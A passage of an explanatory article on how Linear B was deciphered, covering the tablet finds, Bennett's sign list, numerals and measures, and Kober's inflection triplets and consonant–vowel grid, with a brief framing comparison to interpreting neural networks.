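# How Linear B Was Deciphered Without a Bilingual Text, and Whether Neural Networks Can Be Read the Same Way

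## The tablets and what was known before 1945

Linear B is a script that palace officials on Crete and the Greek mainland used to keep accounts in the late Bronze Age, from about 1450 to 1200 BC. Almost all the surviving texts are on clay tablets. Their language is Mycenaean Greek, the earliest form of Greek in surviving records, but nobody knew that until 1952, when Michael Ventris, an English architect, worked out which sounds most of the signs stood for. Ventris had no bilingual, meaning the same text in two languages or scripts, one of them readable, as on the Rosetta Stone. He also didn't know the language beforehand, and for years he expected it to be related to Etruscan. He and his predecessors worked from where each sign occurred, how often, and next to which other signs.

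The decipherment is a useful comparison for a current problem in artificial intelligence. A neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI systems, turns every input into long lists of numbers, and its builders have no dictionary that gives the meaning of those numbers.

### The finds at Knossos and Pylos

Arthur Evans, the keeper of the Ashmolean Museum in Oxford, went to Crete in the 1890s to look for writing. John Chadwick, a Cambridge scholar of Greek who became Ventris's collaborator in 1952, reconstructs Evans's reasoning in *The Decipherment of Linear B* (1958). Heinrich Schliemann had dug up gold at Mycenae on the mainland, but Mycenae had no mines and no obvious natural wealth. Evans concluded that a kingdom that could support so many specialised craftsmen must have kept accounts, though nobody had found any writing there. Engraved seal-stones in the Athens antique shops carried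 what looked like signs, and Evans traced the stones to Crete.

In 1895 a resident of Heraklion showed Evans a piece of burnt clay with signs scratched into it. Judson, in *The Undeciphered Signs of Linear B*, says it may have come to the surface when a Cretan named Minos Kalokairinos dug at nearby Knossos in 1878. Evans bought the site, began digging there in March 1900, and found the first tablet after about a week. Chadwick dates the find to 30 March, while Nash, in *Cracking the Code of Linear B*, quotes Evans's description of it, dated 31 March, as a clay bar "rather like a stone chisel in shape".

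Evans distinguished three Cretan scripts. The oldest, which he named hieroglyphic, consists of small pictures. Linear A, in use from roughly 1750 to 1450 BC, reduces the pictures to outlines. Linear B replaced it at Knossos and shares many of its signs. Scholars still cannot read the hieroglyphic script or Linear A.

The tablets are flat lumps of clay, usually dull grey, ranging from labels little more than an inch across to slabs of about ten inches by five. Scribes scratched the signs with a fine point, from left to right, mostly between ruled lines, and put a short upright stroke between words. In *The Minoan Scripts* (1948), Alice Kober, an American classicist whose work is central to the decipherment, divided the tablets by shape. She called the long narrow ones "palm-leaf" tablets and compared their contents to receipts and requisitions. The larger "page" tablets hold lists, often with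 a total at the bottom.

The scribes did not mean the tablets to last. They left them to dry, and could pound an old tablet to pieces in water to reuse the clay. The Knossos tablets survive because the palace burned down, around 1400 BC by Evans's dating, and the fire baked them hard. It therefore preserved only the tablets in store that day. Kober thought these were a small fraction of what the palace must have written, since the records imply a very elaborate bureaucracy. Some tablets were also lost after excavation, including a newly excavated batch that Evans left in a storeroom overnight and that turned to mud when the roof leaked.

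For almost four decades Knossos was the only place known to have Linear B tablets, although a few painted jars from the mainland carried similar signs. In 1939 Carl Blegen of the University of Cincinnati searched south-western Greece for Pylos, the home of King Nestor in Homer. His first trial trench ran through the archive room of a palace, and that season his team found about 600 tablets in the same script. By the dates then accepted, they were about two centuries younger than the Knossos tablets. The war stopped the dig. Blegen's team photographed the tablets before they were stored in the vaults of the Bank of Athens for the rest of the war.

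### How much of it scholars could see

Few people could work on Linear B in these years, for the simple reason that few of the texts were in print.

| Date | Knossos texts in print | Pylos texts in print |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1930s | 120 from Evans, 38 more from Sundwall | Site not yet dug |
| 1948 | Just over 200 of about 1,800 | 7 of about 600, as photographs |
| 1951 | Still a small part | The 1939 finds, edited by Emmett Bennett |
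| 1952 | *Scripta Minoa II*, with about 1,700 drawings | As in 1951 |

The figures for 1948 come from Kober and those for the 1930s from Chadwick. The number of drawings comes from *Minoan Inscriptions* (1954), a review of the Knossos edition. Judson puts the number of Knossos texts in print at around 120 until the early 1950s. This seems to contradict Kober, but Judson cites Evans's own books, and Kober also counted texts that other people had copied.

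The totals need a similar adjustment. Kober gives 1,800 inscriptions from Knossos, while Judson gives about 3,500 tablets, Nash over 4,000, and World Archaeology's *Linear B Tablets* also over 4,000, including more than 1,000 from Pylos. Most of the gap at Knossos is probably due to differences in what counts as a tablet. Evans's handlist included only the pieces he judged significant, according to Firth's *A Review of the Find-Places of the Linear B Tablets*, whereas Chadwick's figure of three to four thousand explicitly includes many small fragments. The number from Pylos is larger because excavation resumed there in 1952 and produced more tablets. The lower figures are the relevant ones for the decipherment, because Ventris had only about 1,700 drawings from Knossos and 600 texts from Pylos, most of them only in the last year or so of his work.

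Evans caused much of the delay. His first volume on the Cretan scripts, *Scripta Minoa I* (1909), dealt with the hieroglyphic script, and he promised to cover the linear ones later. The First World War interrupted the work, and afterwards he gave his time to *The Palace of Minos*, a huge account of the whole civilisation that included little about the tablets. When the Finnish scholar Johannes Sundwall copied thirty-eight unpublished tablets in Crete and printed them, Evans was furious, since by custom an excavator has the right to publish first. When Evans died in 1941, the second volume was still only notes. His retired friend John Myres took it over with help from Kober and Bennett, but the museum in Heraklion stayed closed until 1950, so Myres had to rely on old drawings, many of them inaccurate.

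Chadwick thought that even with every text available, the chances of deciphering Linear B in Evans's lifetime were very small. But he also thought prompt publication of the tablets would have allowed some progress and prevented a good deal of idle speculation.

### Unknown script, unknown language

A decipherer may face an unknown script, an unknown language, or both, and Chadwick gives an example of each. Old Persian was written in an unknown script, but once deciphered the language was largely intelligible because scholars already knew a related one, Avestan. The German scholar Georg Grotefend, who attacked its wedge-shaped signs in 1802, could begin with the names of kings. Etruscan, once spoken in Italy, is an unknown language in a known script. Its letters are a modified Greek alphabet, so anyone can learn to pronounce an inscription, but no one has found a related language close enough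 to explain the words. Thousands of Etruscan texts survive, but they have not helped much because most are epitaphs that repeat the same phrases.

Neither the script nor the language of Linear B was known, so decipherment looked hopeless. Someone who knows the language can test a guess about a sound by checking whether it produces real words, and someone who knows the script can compare the words with those of other languages. When both are unknown, a guess about the sounds can be supported only by a guess about the language. A bilingual text solves this problem because names sound much alike in both versions, which gives the first sounds, and the readable version gives the meaning.

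Barnett (1949), in a *Spectator* article called *A Lost Language Found*, reported the usual view that nobody could really decipher an unknown writing without a bilingual, and counted the Minoan texts among treasures "for ever out of reach". Ronald Burrows had explained in 1907, in a chapter on *The Minoan Scripts*, that a bilingual was unlikely to turn up because the famous ones come from states where two peoples lived under one government, while Crete and Egypt had only been in contact. Crete also lacked a list of kings like the one that had helped with Old Persian.

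Hittite hieroglyphs, a script of ancient Turkey and Syria and Barnett's own subject, were a partial exception. Before scholars had any long bilingual, they had read about forty of the sixty most common signs, largely from set formulas at the beginnings and ends of inscriptions. They got stuck around 1935. A long parallel text in Phoenician, found at Karatepe in 1947, confirmed most of what they had guessed. They had advantages that students of Linear B lacked, including a silver seal with a king's name in both hieroglyphs and readable cuneiform.

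Kober was more hopeful than the pessimists, even though she wrote that an unknown language in an unknown script cannot be deciphered "bilingual or no bilingual". Even with the Rosetta Stone, found in 1799, scholars had needed a quarter of a century to reach a convincing result. She thought the first step was to find out either what the language was or how the signs sounded. She expected the grammar to show in the spelling and provide a clue to one or the other.

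Other attempts relied on guesswork. In 1931 F. G. Gordon assumed that the language was related to Basque, identified each sign as a picture of something, and gave it the Basque name of that thing. He read stock inventories as elegiac poems, in one case after turning the tablet upside down. Bedřich Hrozný was a much more serious scholar, who had shown that cuneiform Hittite belongs to the same family as Greek and Latin. In 1949 he matched Linear B signs with look-alikes from half a dozen other scripts, and read a tablet from Pylos as describing a palace that had consumed everything and a bad field that owed tribute in saffron. Scholars now read the same tablet as recording leases held by a priestess and some others, with a quantity of wheat.

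### Syllabaries and the Cypriot script

The type of script was less of a mystery than the language. A sign in an alphabet stands roughly for a single sound, while a sign in a syllabary stands for a syllable. The English word "individual" has ten letters, but a syllabic spelling would take five signs, in-di-vi-du-al. Japanese has a syllabic script, kana, in which Hiroshima takes four signs, hi-ro-shi-ma. This suits Japanese because nearly all its syllables end in a vowel. English would be awkward to write this way because a single syllable can contain many consonants, as in "strength".

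The number of signs in a script indicates its type. Alphabets seldom have more than about thirty letters, kana, a syllabary, has forty-eight basic signs, and Chinese, where a sign stands for a whole word, needs thousands. Linear B has roughly ninety signs that spell words, too many for an alphabet and far too few for a script like Chinese, which suggests a syllabary. Chadwick counted eighty-nine and the Cambridge Faculty of Classics' *The Decipherment Process* gives eighty-seven; a few are so rare that they may be variants of others. Evans had already suspected a syllabary in 1901, from the average length of the words.

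An alphabet shows that "no" and "na" begin with the same consonant, but in a syllabary they are two separate signs whose shapes need not show this.

The Cypriot syllabary was the obvious place to look for help with Linear B. People on Cyprus used it to write Greek from at least the sixth century BC to the third or second, long after Linear B had disappeared. Scholars deciphered it in the 1870s, starting from bilingual inscriptions in Phoenician and in the Greek alphabet. Each sign stands for a vowel or a consonant plus a vowel, which fits Greek badly. The signs for k also stand for g and kh. No sign stands for a consonant alone, so scribes added vowels that nobody pronounced and left out n before another consonant. They wrote *anthropos*, "man", as a-to-ro-po-se.

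About seven Cypriot signs closely resemble signs of Linear B. Many would-be decipherers carried over the Cypriot sounds for these signs and for others that looked much less alike. But related scripts can give the same shape different sounds, as the Greek and Roman alphabets do with X. Ventris later used a few of the Cypriot sounds with more care.

### Why almost nobody expected Greek

Evans believed the civilisation he had found was not Greek. It was older than anything comparable on the mainland, and Greek legend told of Athens sending young people as tribute to Minos, king of Crete. He named the civilisation Minoan after Minos and treated Mycenaean Greece as its province, which would explain why their art looked so similar. He therefore took the language of the tablets to be Minoan too, and most people assumed that Linear A and Linear B recorded the same language.

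Greek place-names gave independent evidence that a lost language had once been spoken in the region. Many of them, such as Korinthos and Zakunthos, mean nothing in Greek and share a small set of endings. Place-names can outlive the language they came from. Several English rivers, for example, still have the Celtic name Avon.

The scribes of Knossos did not follow Cypriot spelling rules, and they left a final s unwritten. Greek words very often end in s, so Cypriot texts are full of words that end in the sign *se*. Linear B has a sign of almost the same shape, number 09 in the standard list, but it hardly ever ends a word. This seemed to settle that the language was not Greek, an inference that assumed the two scripts shared the same spelling rules.

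Evans even had a Greek word in front of him, on a Knossos tablet that shows horses' heads with numerals. Beside the smaller heads, which have no mane, is a word of two simple signs, 11 and 02. With the sounds of the similar Cypriot signs it reads po-lo, and the Greek for "foal" is *polos*. Evans noticed this and, with some reluctance, put it down to coincidence. By itself it might well have been one, since matching two signs by eye is weak evidence.

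Some scholars doubted the wider theory. Greek dialects gave good reason to think that the mainland Mycenaeans, at least, spoke Greek, because the dialect of Arcadia, in the middle of the Peloponnese, closely resembles that of distant Cyprus, which Mycenaeans had settled. The archaeologist Alan Wace openly questioned Evans's view that Crete had ruled the mainland, and according to Chadwick he was kept from digging in Greece for a considerable time as a result. Kober, who took no side on whether the tablets were in Greek, attacked the idea of a single Minoan language. She could find at most fifteen identical words among some 700 in Linear B and 400 in Linear A. She also rejected the argument from a common culture, pointing out that Europe had long had a common culture but many languages.

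The discovery at Pylos should have reopened the question, because a palace in Homer's Greece had kept its accounts in the supposedly Minoan script. Evans's followers explained the find by suggesting that the tablets were loot from Crete, or that Mycenaean raiders had carried off Cretan scribes, who went on keeping accounts in their own language, much as clerks in medieval England kept them in Latin. They also suggested that the Mycenaeans were not Greeks. Chadwick found the theory of captured scribes more plausible than that of loot, but doubted that a people without writing would import accountants unless its economy had come to need them.

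Ventris shared the general view that the language was not Greek. In 1940, aged eighteen and careful not to tell the editor his age, he published an article in the *American Journal of Archaeology* proposing that it was related to Etruscan. He wrote that the idea that it might be Greek rested on "a deliberate disregard for historical plausibility".

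## Sorting signs and words without reading them

By 1951 scholars of Linear B knew what most of the tablets were about, which signs spelled words, and what a handful of the words meant, although they could not pronounce them. They had learned this by comparing handwriting, counting, and looking at the pictures and the layout.

### One sign or two

The first task was to decide which marks were the same sign. An English reader recognises the letter *a* in six people's handwriting because there are only twenty-six letters and the rest of the word helps. Someone who knows neither the full set of signs nor the words has no such help. Two similar shapes may be signs for different syllables, or the same sign written by two scribes. The handwriting varied so much that, according to *The Minoan Linear Signary*, a chapter of *Scripta Minoa II*, no sign in its printed tables exactly matches any sign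 on a tablet.

If an editor counts two forms of one sign as separate signs, the same word written by two scribes can look like two words. Merging two different signs can make different words look identical. Kober and Ventris later relied on finding words that matched except for one sign, so they needed a sign list with few errors of either kind.

For decades scholars had no agreed list of signs. The printing type that Oxford cast for Evans included many characters that were only variants of others, and *The Minoan Linear Signary* says that the type's first display sheet, from 1901, numbered them "in no intelligible order". *Scripta Minoa II* still confused some signs with one another and split others into separate signs. In 1948 Kober complained that every scholar who tried to improve the list added to the confusion by making a new one. Scholars disagreed about how many signs there were,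 whether some of them existed, and which ones spelled words. Their disagreement also made a shared vocabulary impossible, because a vocabulary needs a fixed order like that of the alphabet. Kober herself had published two misread words, one because of a printing error and the other because a photograph had misled her.

Emmett Bennett established the list of signs in his 1947 doctoral thesis. According to Palaima (2017), in *Emmett L. Bennett, Jr., Michael G.F. Ventris, Alice E. Kober, Cryptanalysis, Decipherment*, he had worked during the war on the first stage of analysing coded Japanese messages. Palaima describes the sorting of variants as removing "noise" from the data. Bennett compared examples of each sign and made a table showing how far its form could vary. The two-digit numbers now in use follow his grouping of signs that are built alike. He was unable to settle only the rarest signs.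 Signs 18 and 19 occur just a few times, and Chadwick could not say whether they were separate signs or forms of 17.

Scholars have not yet agreed on a list of signs for some undeciphered scripts. *Neural Representation Learning for Scribal Hands of Linear B* (2021) reports that Cypro-Minoan, the Bronze Age script of Cyprus, still has no agreed list. For the Indus script of ancient South Asia, *The Indus Script and Economics* (2018) cites lists of 386, 417 and 694 signs by three different scholars. *How Non-Linguistic Is the Indus Sign System?* (2026) uses a fourth system, which has 584 signs, and warns against comparing that figure directly with the others.

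### What the number of signs implies

A count of a script's signs should include only those that spell words. Kober pointed out that would-be decipherers who matched Minoan signs with Cypriot ones were choosing from well over 300 signs, because they had lumped together several scripts, pictures and signs for measures. Linear B alone has about 89 signs that spell words, which suggested that it was a syllabary.

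We can work out what kind of syllabary Linear B is from the number of signs. If each sign stands for a vowel or for a consonant plus a vowel, a language with V vowels and C consonants needs V × (C + 1) signs, where the extra 1 is for the plain vowels. The Cypriot syllabary distinguishes five vowels and twelve consonants, so a full set would have 5 × 13 = 65 signs, of which Chadwick counts fifty-four in use. Ninety signs would suit a language with five vowels and seventeen consonants, which is an ordinary number of consonants. If the script also had signs for syllables that end in a consonant, such as *kan* or *tos*, it could need another 5 × 17 × 17 = 1,445 signs.

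This inference does not depend on an exact count. Evans's 1901 estimate of about 70 common signs would have led to the same conclusion. Kober still called the simple syllabary an assumption that nobody could yet prove, and used it to see what would follow. She chose it because the total was close to that of the Cypriot script, and because other kinds of syllabic writing needed too many signs, as cuneiform did, or too few, as the script of Sanskrit did.

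A count can also be too low, because rare signs may be missing from the texts that survive. The crystallographer Alan Mackay (1964), in *On the Type-Fount of the Phaistos Disc*, estimated how many were missing in one extreme case. The Phaistos Disc is a single clay disc, found in southern Crete in 1908, with pictorial signs stamped on both sides. Mackay worked from the frequencies of the signs, using a computer, and checked the method on several known scripts. A blog post, *How many Linear A signs do we have?* (2010), gives a simple formula of Mackay's that needs only the length of the text in signs, L, and the number of different signs in it, A. The post misprints the formula, but its worked example fits this version, where T is the estimated full number of signs:

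T = (L × A) / (L − A)

The Disc has 241 signs of 45 different kinds, so the estimated size of the full set is T = (241 × 45) / 196, or about 55. That leaves ten signs that don't appear on the Disc, the same number Mackay reported. Ventris had guessed in 1940 that the full set could hardly be much more than 60, since most of the signs on the Disc occur several times. Kober thought the number could not even be conjectured.

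The formula models how nearly every sign is new early in a text and almost none are later on. For a script with 90 signs, it predicts 45 different signs in a text 90 signs long and 86 in a text of 2,000. The blog post applied it to the Linear A tablets from Hagia Triada in Crete, which have roughly 2,000 signs of 77 kinds. The formula predicted 80 kinds in the whole script, and scholars recognise between 80 and 85. According to the post, the formula does worse on repetitive texts and gives too low a total when some signs are very rare. Both problems apply to Linear B, which has formulaic lists and a handful of very rare signs. But even a dozen undiscovered signs would not have changed how the script is classified.

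### Numbers and measures

The numerals were the easiest part, and Evans tabulated them early. A short vertical stroke is 1, a horizontal stroke 10, a circle 100, a circle with rays 1,000, and a circle with rays and a central bar 10,000. The system has no zero and no place value, so scribes repeated each mark as often as necessary, much as in Roman numerals, and needed fifteen marks to write 12,345.

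Sums confirm these values. Kober cites a Linear A tablet that lists ten words, each followed by one vertical stroke, and gives the total as one horizontal stroke, so the horizontal stroke must mean ten. Linear B uses the same numerals, and a few complete additions on its tablets give the same values. For Cretan hieroglyphic, no complete addition had been found, and Kober said only that a decimal system was the one logical explanation of the facts.

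Linear A has special signs for fractions. *Ideograms and Supplementals and Regional Interaction* (1989) considers their similarity to Egyptian fractions the best evidence that outside writing systems influenced the Cretan scripts. Linear B has no fraction signs. Its scribes recorded remainders in smaller units, as people in Britain once wrote sums in pounds, shillings and pence. A reader can sometimes work out the ratio between such units from the numbers alone. In old British accounts, for example, the pence never go above eleven because twelve make a shilling.

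Bennett worked out the Linear B measures in 1950. He found one series of units for weight and two others that shared their smaller units but had different large ones. He correctly guessed that one of these two was for dry goods and the other for liquids. English measures similarly use pints and quarts for both, but bushels for grain and gallons for liquids. The measures narrowed down what an unidentified sign could represent, since a sign counted in liquid units, for example, could not stand for sheep.

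### Pictures and spelled words

Linear B has two main kinds of sign, which can be told apart by their layout. Signs that spell words come in groups separated by upright word-dividers. Chadwick says the groups are two to eight signs long. Kober found that most had three or four signs, and she knew of only 24 groups of six signs and six groups of seven. A sign that stands alone before a numeral is normally an ideogram, which represents the thing being counted.

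The Linear B scribes never split a word between two lines. They kept each number on the same line as its entry, and if an entry did not fit, they moved all of it down. This usually makes it obvious which word goes with which picture and number. The Linear A scribes at Hagia Triada split words and even numbers across lines, and it is often unclear which line a sign belongs to. The Linear B layout is so regular that Kober thought scholars could restore many broken words almost with certainty from their position on the tablet.

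Some ideograms are easy to recognise, among them man, woman, horse, pig, cup, sword, chariot and wheel. Others are too stylised to recognise by eye, but the signs around them help identify them. Three unknown signs regularly appeared alongside HORSE and PIG, so they probably stood for livestock too. Scholars found it harder to tell which animal each one was, and they made mistakes. Bennett used the ideograms to sort the Pylos tablets by subject, and gave each class a letter prefix. After the decipherment, Chadwick called the classification remarkably accurate. The prefixes are still in use. A Knossos tablet about chariots, for example, is numbered Sc 230.

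Scribes also used some syllabic signs on their own as ideograms for commodities. Only the position of these signs shows whether they are part of a word or an ideogram.

A sign's appearance could also mislead. Evans thought sign 61 looked like a throne and sceptre, and sign 08 descends from the double axe, which often appears in Cretan religious scenes. Many words begin with one or the other. Evans concluded that, besides standing for sounds, the signs served as silent labels, with 61 marking royal words and 08 religious ones, much as cuneiform scribes put a special sign in front of a town's name. Few specialists apart from Hrozný accepted this. Both signs only stand for vowels, as Ventris later worked out from their positions in words.

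### Words and their neighbours

Scholars could apply the same kind of reasoning to words. Chadwick calls this the "combinatory" method, because it studies a word in its various combinations with ideograms, numbers and other words. These were its main rules:

| Where the word stands | What it probably is |
|---|---|
| In a list, each word followed by MAN 1 or WOMAN 1 | A person's name |
| Before MAN or WOMAN and a larger number, on several tablets | An occupation or group, such as "tailors" or "men of Phaistos" |
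| Regularly beside one ideogram | The name of the thing pictured |
| One of several words that occur beside the same ideogram | A description of a particular type |
| Before the sum at the end of a list | "Total" |

The first rule already applied to two Knossos tablets that Evans published in 1935. Palaima counts 42 women's names on one and 65 men's names on the other, all marked by ideograms. The rule can only show that a word is probably a name, because a title held by only one person would look the same in such a list.

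Generalising about word endings was also risky. *Linear Script B*, another chapter of *Scripta Minoa II*, reported in 1952 that further analysis had not confirmed earlier claims about "feminine" suffixes.

The method sorts words into kinds but usually can't determine their exact meanings. A word that stands before MAN 12 might mean bakers or rowers. Because the method doesn't use sounds, its results could later be used as an independent check on any proposed reading.

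### "Total" and grammatical gender

The word for "total" was an exception, because its position gives the meaning almost exactly. In Linear A, a word spelled with two signs that Kober called "flying bird" and "cross" regularly comes before the sum. In Linear B she found three candidates for the word, which looked as if they might be related. None resembled the Linear A word, and she took this as strong evidence that the two scripts recorded different languages.

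Two of the Linear B forms, 05-12 and 05-31, proved especially useful. They begin with the same sign and end with different ones. In 1948 Kober thought the change might mark either gender or number. In *"Total" in Minoan (Linear Class B)*, Kober (1949) showed that the change marked gender.

The argument starts from the pictures of men and women, which are easy to tell apart. In lists of men, the word for "total" is 05-12, and in lists of women it is 05-31. Lists of animals use one form or the other, depending on whether the scribe added two short cross-bars to the upright stroke of the animal's ideogram or split the stroke into a fork. Evans had guessed that the bars meant a male and the fork a female, and Sundwall had guessed the reverse. Kober showed that Evans was right, because the animals with cross-bars share their form of "total" with men and the forked ones share theirs with women.

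Swords were the most informative case, because the word for "total" also takes the form used for women when swords are counted. A sword has no sex, so the form could not depend only on whether the things counted were male or female. The language had to put nouns in classes and change other words to match, as French does with *le* and *la*. Basque, which Gordon had used to try to read the tablets, has no such classes.

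The label "feminine" did not quite fit the swords. Once scholars could read the tablets, they found that the Greek word for these swords is a neuter plural, and the script spells "total" the same way for neuter plurals as for feminine ones. Kober could show that swords and women took the same form of "total", but she could not tell from the spelling that their genders differed.

### The boy and girl problem

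Two other words confused scholars for longer. Many tablets list the ideogram WOMAN, the word 70-54 and the word 70-42, each followed by a number. In 1927 the Oxford scholar A. E. Cowley, following a suggestion by Evans, proposed that the two words referred to the women's children, boys and girls. Other scholars accepted the idea, and it was correct.

Nobody could tell which word meant "boy" and which meant "girl". Cowley and Evans both chose wrongly, and in 1948 Kober reported that scholars still disagreed. On the tablets, both words begin with sign 70 and come after the women. Neither has a picture of a boy or girl next to it, so every entry would be just as plausible with the two meanings swapped.

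To settle the matter, Ventris used words whose gender was clear from the ideograms beside them. In 1951 he compared pairs of related words that appeared with the ideograms for men and women, and listed the endings of each. He put sign 42 among the masculine endings and sign 54 opposite it among the feminine ones, which makes 70-42 "boy" and 70-54 "girl". The Greek readings of the following year matched this.

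## Kober's triplets and the discovery of shared consonants

The two forms of the word for "total" differed only in the last sign, as did the words for "boy" and "girl". Between 1945 and 1948 Alice Kober showed that many other Linear B words also changed their endings in a regular pattern. From this pattern, she worked out which signs began with the same consonant, although she didn't know what any of the consonants were.

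An inflected language changes the endings of words to mark their grammatical roles. In Latin, for example, *dominus* is "master" as the subject of a sentence, and *domini* can mean "of the master". Kober argued in a 1945 paper, quoted in Wheeler's *Charting the Unknown*, that in an inflected language "certain signs are bound to appear over and over again" at particular places in the word. The paper covered the Knossos chariot tablets, the only Linear B texts Kober knew that seemed to contain complete sentences. She also thought she could identify verbs in them, because a few unusually long words kept appearing at or near the ends of sentences.

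### Words that change with the kind of tablet

Kober started from the lists. In some, most words ended in one sign or a small set of signs, and in others a different sign or set was more common. She then looked for words that appeared in both kinds of list. If we write each sign as a letter, a word spelled ABCD in one kind of list was spelled ABCE in the other. The same word also appeared as ABX at fixed positions on some of the long, narrow "palm-leaf" tablets.

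One of these words looks like this in the modern numbering:

| Pattern | Signs | Modern transcription |
|---|---|---|
| ABX | 03-28-05 | pa-i-to |
| ABCD | 03-28-37-36 | pa-i-ti-jo |
| ABCE | 03-28-37-57 | pa-i-ti-ja |

Kober had no equivalent of the last column. She could see that all three forms began with 03-28, followed by 37 in two of them and by 05 in the shortest.

In 1948 Kober printed six sets of this kind, each with three forms. All but two of the eighteen forms were already in print, so other scholars could check most of them. Two types had many examples, and the other four were rarer. She wrote that the change was so regular in certain words that she could predict it. The words seemed to be nouns, so she called the three forms "cases", as in Latin grammar, and was "tempted" to name the whole pattern the First Declension. Other scholars later called the sets "Kober's triplets",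 which Chadwick describes as irreverent.

Kober worried that the resemblances might be accidental, since unrelated words often begin alike. Her English examples were *gentian* and *gentile*, and *hearse* and *heart*. The 700 or so sign-groups in the published Linear B texts make about 245,000 possible pairs. If all ninety signs were equally common, two words would begin with the same two signs once in 90 × 90 = 8,100 cases, so about thirty pairs would do so by chance. The true number is higher because some signs are much more common than others. A resemblance like that between ABX and ABCD, which share only their first two signs, is therefore weak evidence that two words are related.

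Kober therefore accepted a set only if the contexts supported it. Its forms had to appear on the same kinds of tablet, and in the same positions, as other words with the same endings. Chance could produce one pair of similar words, but it was very unlikely to give word after word the same final signs, 36 and 57, and to put them on the right kinds of tablet each time. She added the rarer types because their forms appeared in the same contexts as the common ones, often on the same tablets.

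Kober seldom found words in Linear A that might share a stem, and those she did find varied in a different way. If chance alone produced triplets, Linear A should have had some too, though fewer because its vocabulary was smaller.

### Why two signs must share a consonant

Latin makes the next step easier to follow. The stem of *dominus* is *domin-*, which ends in a consonant, and the endings *-us*, *-i* and *-o* follow it. Suppose a scribe wrote these words in a simple syllabary and left out the final s. No sign stands for n alone, so the scribe has to write the n together with the vowel of the ending:

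- do-mi-nu
- do-mi-ni
- do-mi-no

Someone who cannot read the script sees two signs stay the same and a third change. The signs for *nu*, *ni* and *no* may look nothing alike, but they all begin with n because the n belongs to the stem, which has not changed.

The same reasoning applies to 03-28-05 and 03-28-37-36. If the stem ends in a consonant, that consonant must be part of both 05 and 37, and the two signs differ only in their vowels. We now know that 05 is *to* and 37 is *ti*, so the stem is spelled *pa-i-t-*. Another triplet is 08-73-30-12, 08-73-30-41-36 and 08-73-30-41-57, so by the same argument 12 and 41, now read as *so* and *si*, share a consonant.

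The argument depends on the stem ending in a consonant. Chadwick gives Japanese as an example of a language where it would fail. Japanese marks the role of a noun with small separate words after it. *Hito*, "person", is a complete word by itself and becomes *hito-ha*, *hito-no* or *hito-wo*, written *hi-to-ha*, *hi-to-no* and *hi-to-wo* in the syllabic script. A decipherer who applied Kober's argument would again see two constant signs and a changing third, and would wrongly conclude that *ha*, *no* and *wo* share a consonant.

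Chadwick also explains how to distinguish the two kinds of language. Japanese adds the same few particles to every noun, while a language like Latin has several sets of endings. He is discussing the larger collection of word endings that Ventris had by 1951, but the triplets alone support a similar argument. If 05 and 37 were separate particles or parts of particles, we would expect to find them after other nouns too. Instead, words of the second type have 12 and 41 in the same places, and the other types have other signs. The last sign of the longer forms is always 36 or 57. It is simpler to suppose that all the nouns take the same endings and that their stems end in different consonants than to suppose that each group of nouns had its own set of particles.

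One of the six sets didn't give a link of this kind. Kober noted that the word in her column E had the forms ABCD, ABCE and ABC. Its longer forms each added a sign to the shortest one, so no sign took the place of another.

A similar argument shows which signs share a vowel. In Latin, *amicus* and *numerus* belong to the same declension, so "of the friend" and "of the number" both end in *-i*, *amici* and *numeri*. The final syllables *ci* and *ri* have different consonants and the same vowel. In the triplets, 05 ends the short form of one word and 12 ends the short form of another. If the two words take the same endings, 05 and 12 share a vowel, and so do 37 and 41, which stand in the same place in the longer forms. The argument fails if the words belong to different declensions. Wheeler gives the Latin forms *famae* and *puellae*, from a declension that uses *-ae* where *amicus* and *numerus*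 use *-i*. Kober had some protection against this mistake, since all the words she compared had the same signs, 36 and 57, after the sign that changed.

### Five consonants and two vowels

Kober put these relationships into a small table in *The Minoan Scripts*, under the heading "Beginning of a tentative phonetic pattern". Signs in the same row share a consonant, and signs in the same column share a vowel. In modern numbers the first two rows are:

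| | Vowel 1 | Vowel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Consonant 1 | 37 | 05 |
| Consonant 2 | 41 | 12 |

The rows for consonants 3, 4 and 5 also hold two signs each, and both signs in a row come from one type of word. Wheeler compared the table with the accepted readings and found that the first column has the vowel i, the second has the vowel o, and all ten signs are in the right places. Later writers call this layout the grid.

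Kober writes that the table explains the relationships of "eight of the signs", but its five rows of two make ten. Judson reproduces the table with five rows, and Wheeler also counts ten signs. The "eight" is probably a slip. It would fit a table based on four words, so perhaps Kober added a row after she wrote the sentence. Her footnotes are also inconsistent about which column was irregular. One names column E, the fifth of six, while in another she writes that the first five columns follow the pattern and the sixth must be ignored.

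The second of these footnotes sets out three assumptions behind the table:

1. Linear B is a simple syllabary, in which each sign stands for a consonant plus a vowel, or for one of these alone.
2. The stem of each word includes the consonant of the sign that changes. This is the second-to-last sign in the two longer forms and the last sign in the short one.
3. The words all belong to the same declension. The vowel after the stem is therefore the same for all of them in the two longer forms, and changes to another vowel, again the same for all, in the short form.

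The number of signs made the first assumption probable but not certain. The second rules out the Japanese case, and the third rules out a mixture of declensions. Since all three were "unprovable", she wrote, the table "has no validity". But she added that if someone worked out the inflection more fully, built a reasonably complete table on assumptions like these, and found the relationships between the signs "mutually confirmatory", that agreement might prove the assumptions. In the main text she said of the theory of inflection that "if more evidence is not found, it is wrong".

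Agreement could count as evidence because the entries in a table like this can contradict each other. Suppose a new set of words had 05 in one form and 41 in another. By the second assumption, 05 and 41 would share a consonant. Since 05 already shares one with 37, and 41 with 12, all four signs would belong in one row. But 05 and 12 are also in the same column, so they would have the same consonant and the same vowel, and the script would have two signs for one syllable. That can happen occasionally, but if it happened often, at least one assumption would have to be wrong. With wrong assumptions, contradictions should become more common as more words go into the table, so a large table with few contradictions would be strong evidence that the assumptions are right.

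Kober's ten signs were too few for such a test. Each row rested on one type of word, and no sign had to fit evidence from two types. More examples of the same type would have shown that the alternation was regular, but not that a shared consonant caused it. So her caution was justified, even though every placement in the printed table turned out to be correct.

With a table like this, learning the sound of one sign also narrows down the sounds of others. If someone found out that 37 was *ti*, then 05 would have to be t plus another vowel, and 41 another consonant plus i. If they then learned that 12 was *so*, 05 would have to be *to* and 41 *si*. Taken separately, the ten signs would need ten identifications, but the table leaves only five consonants and two vowels to find.

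The grid also limits guessing. In a 1954 lecture, which Palaima quotes, Ventris said that every assumed value "automatically leads to a 'chain reaction'" among the signs in its row and column. Anyone who gave sign 37 a convenient sound to read one word would change the possible sounds of several other signs, and so the possible readings of every word that contained them. Hrozný had taken his sounds sign by sign from look-alikes in other scripts, so he never faced this constraint. Ventris thought the method effectively disproved such arbitrary readings.

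### Place names and their adjectives

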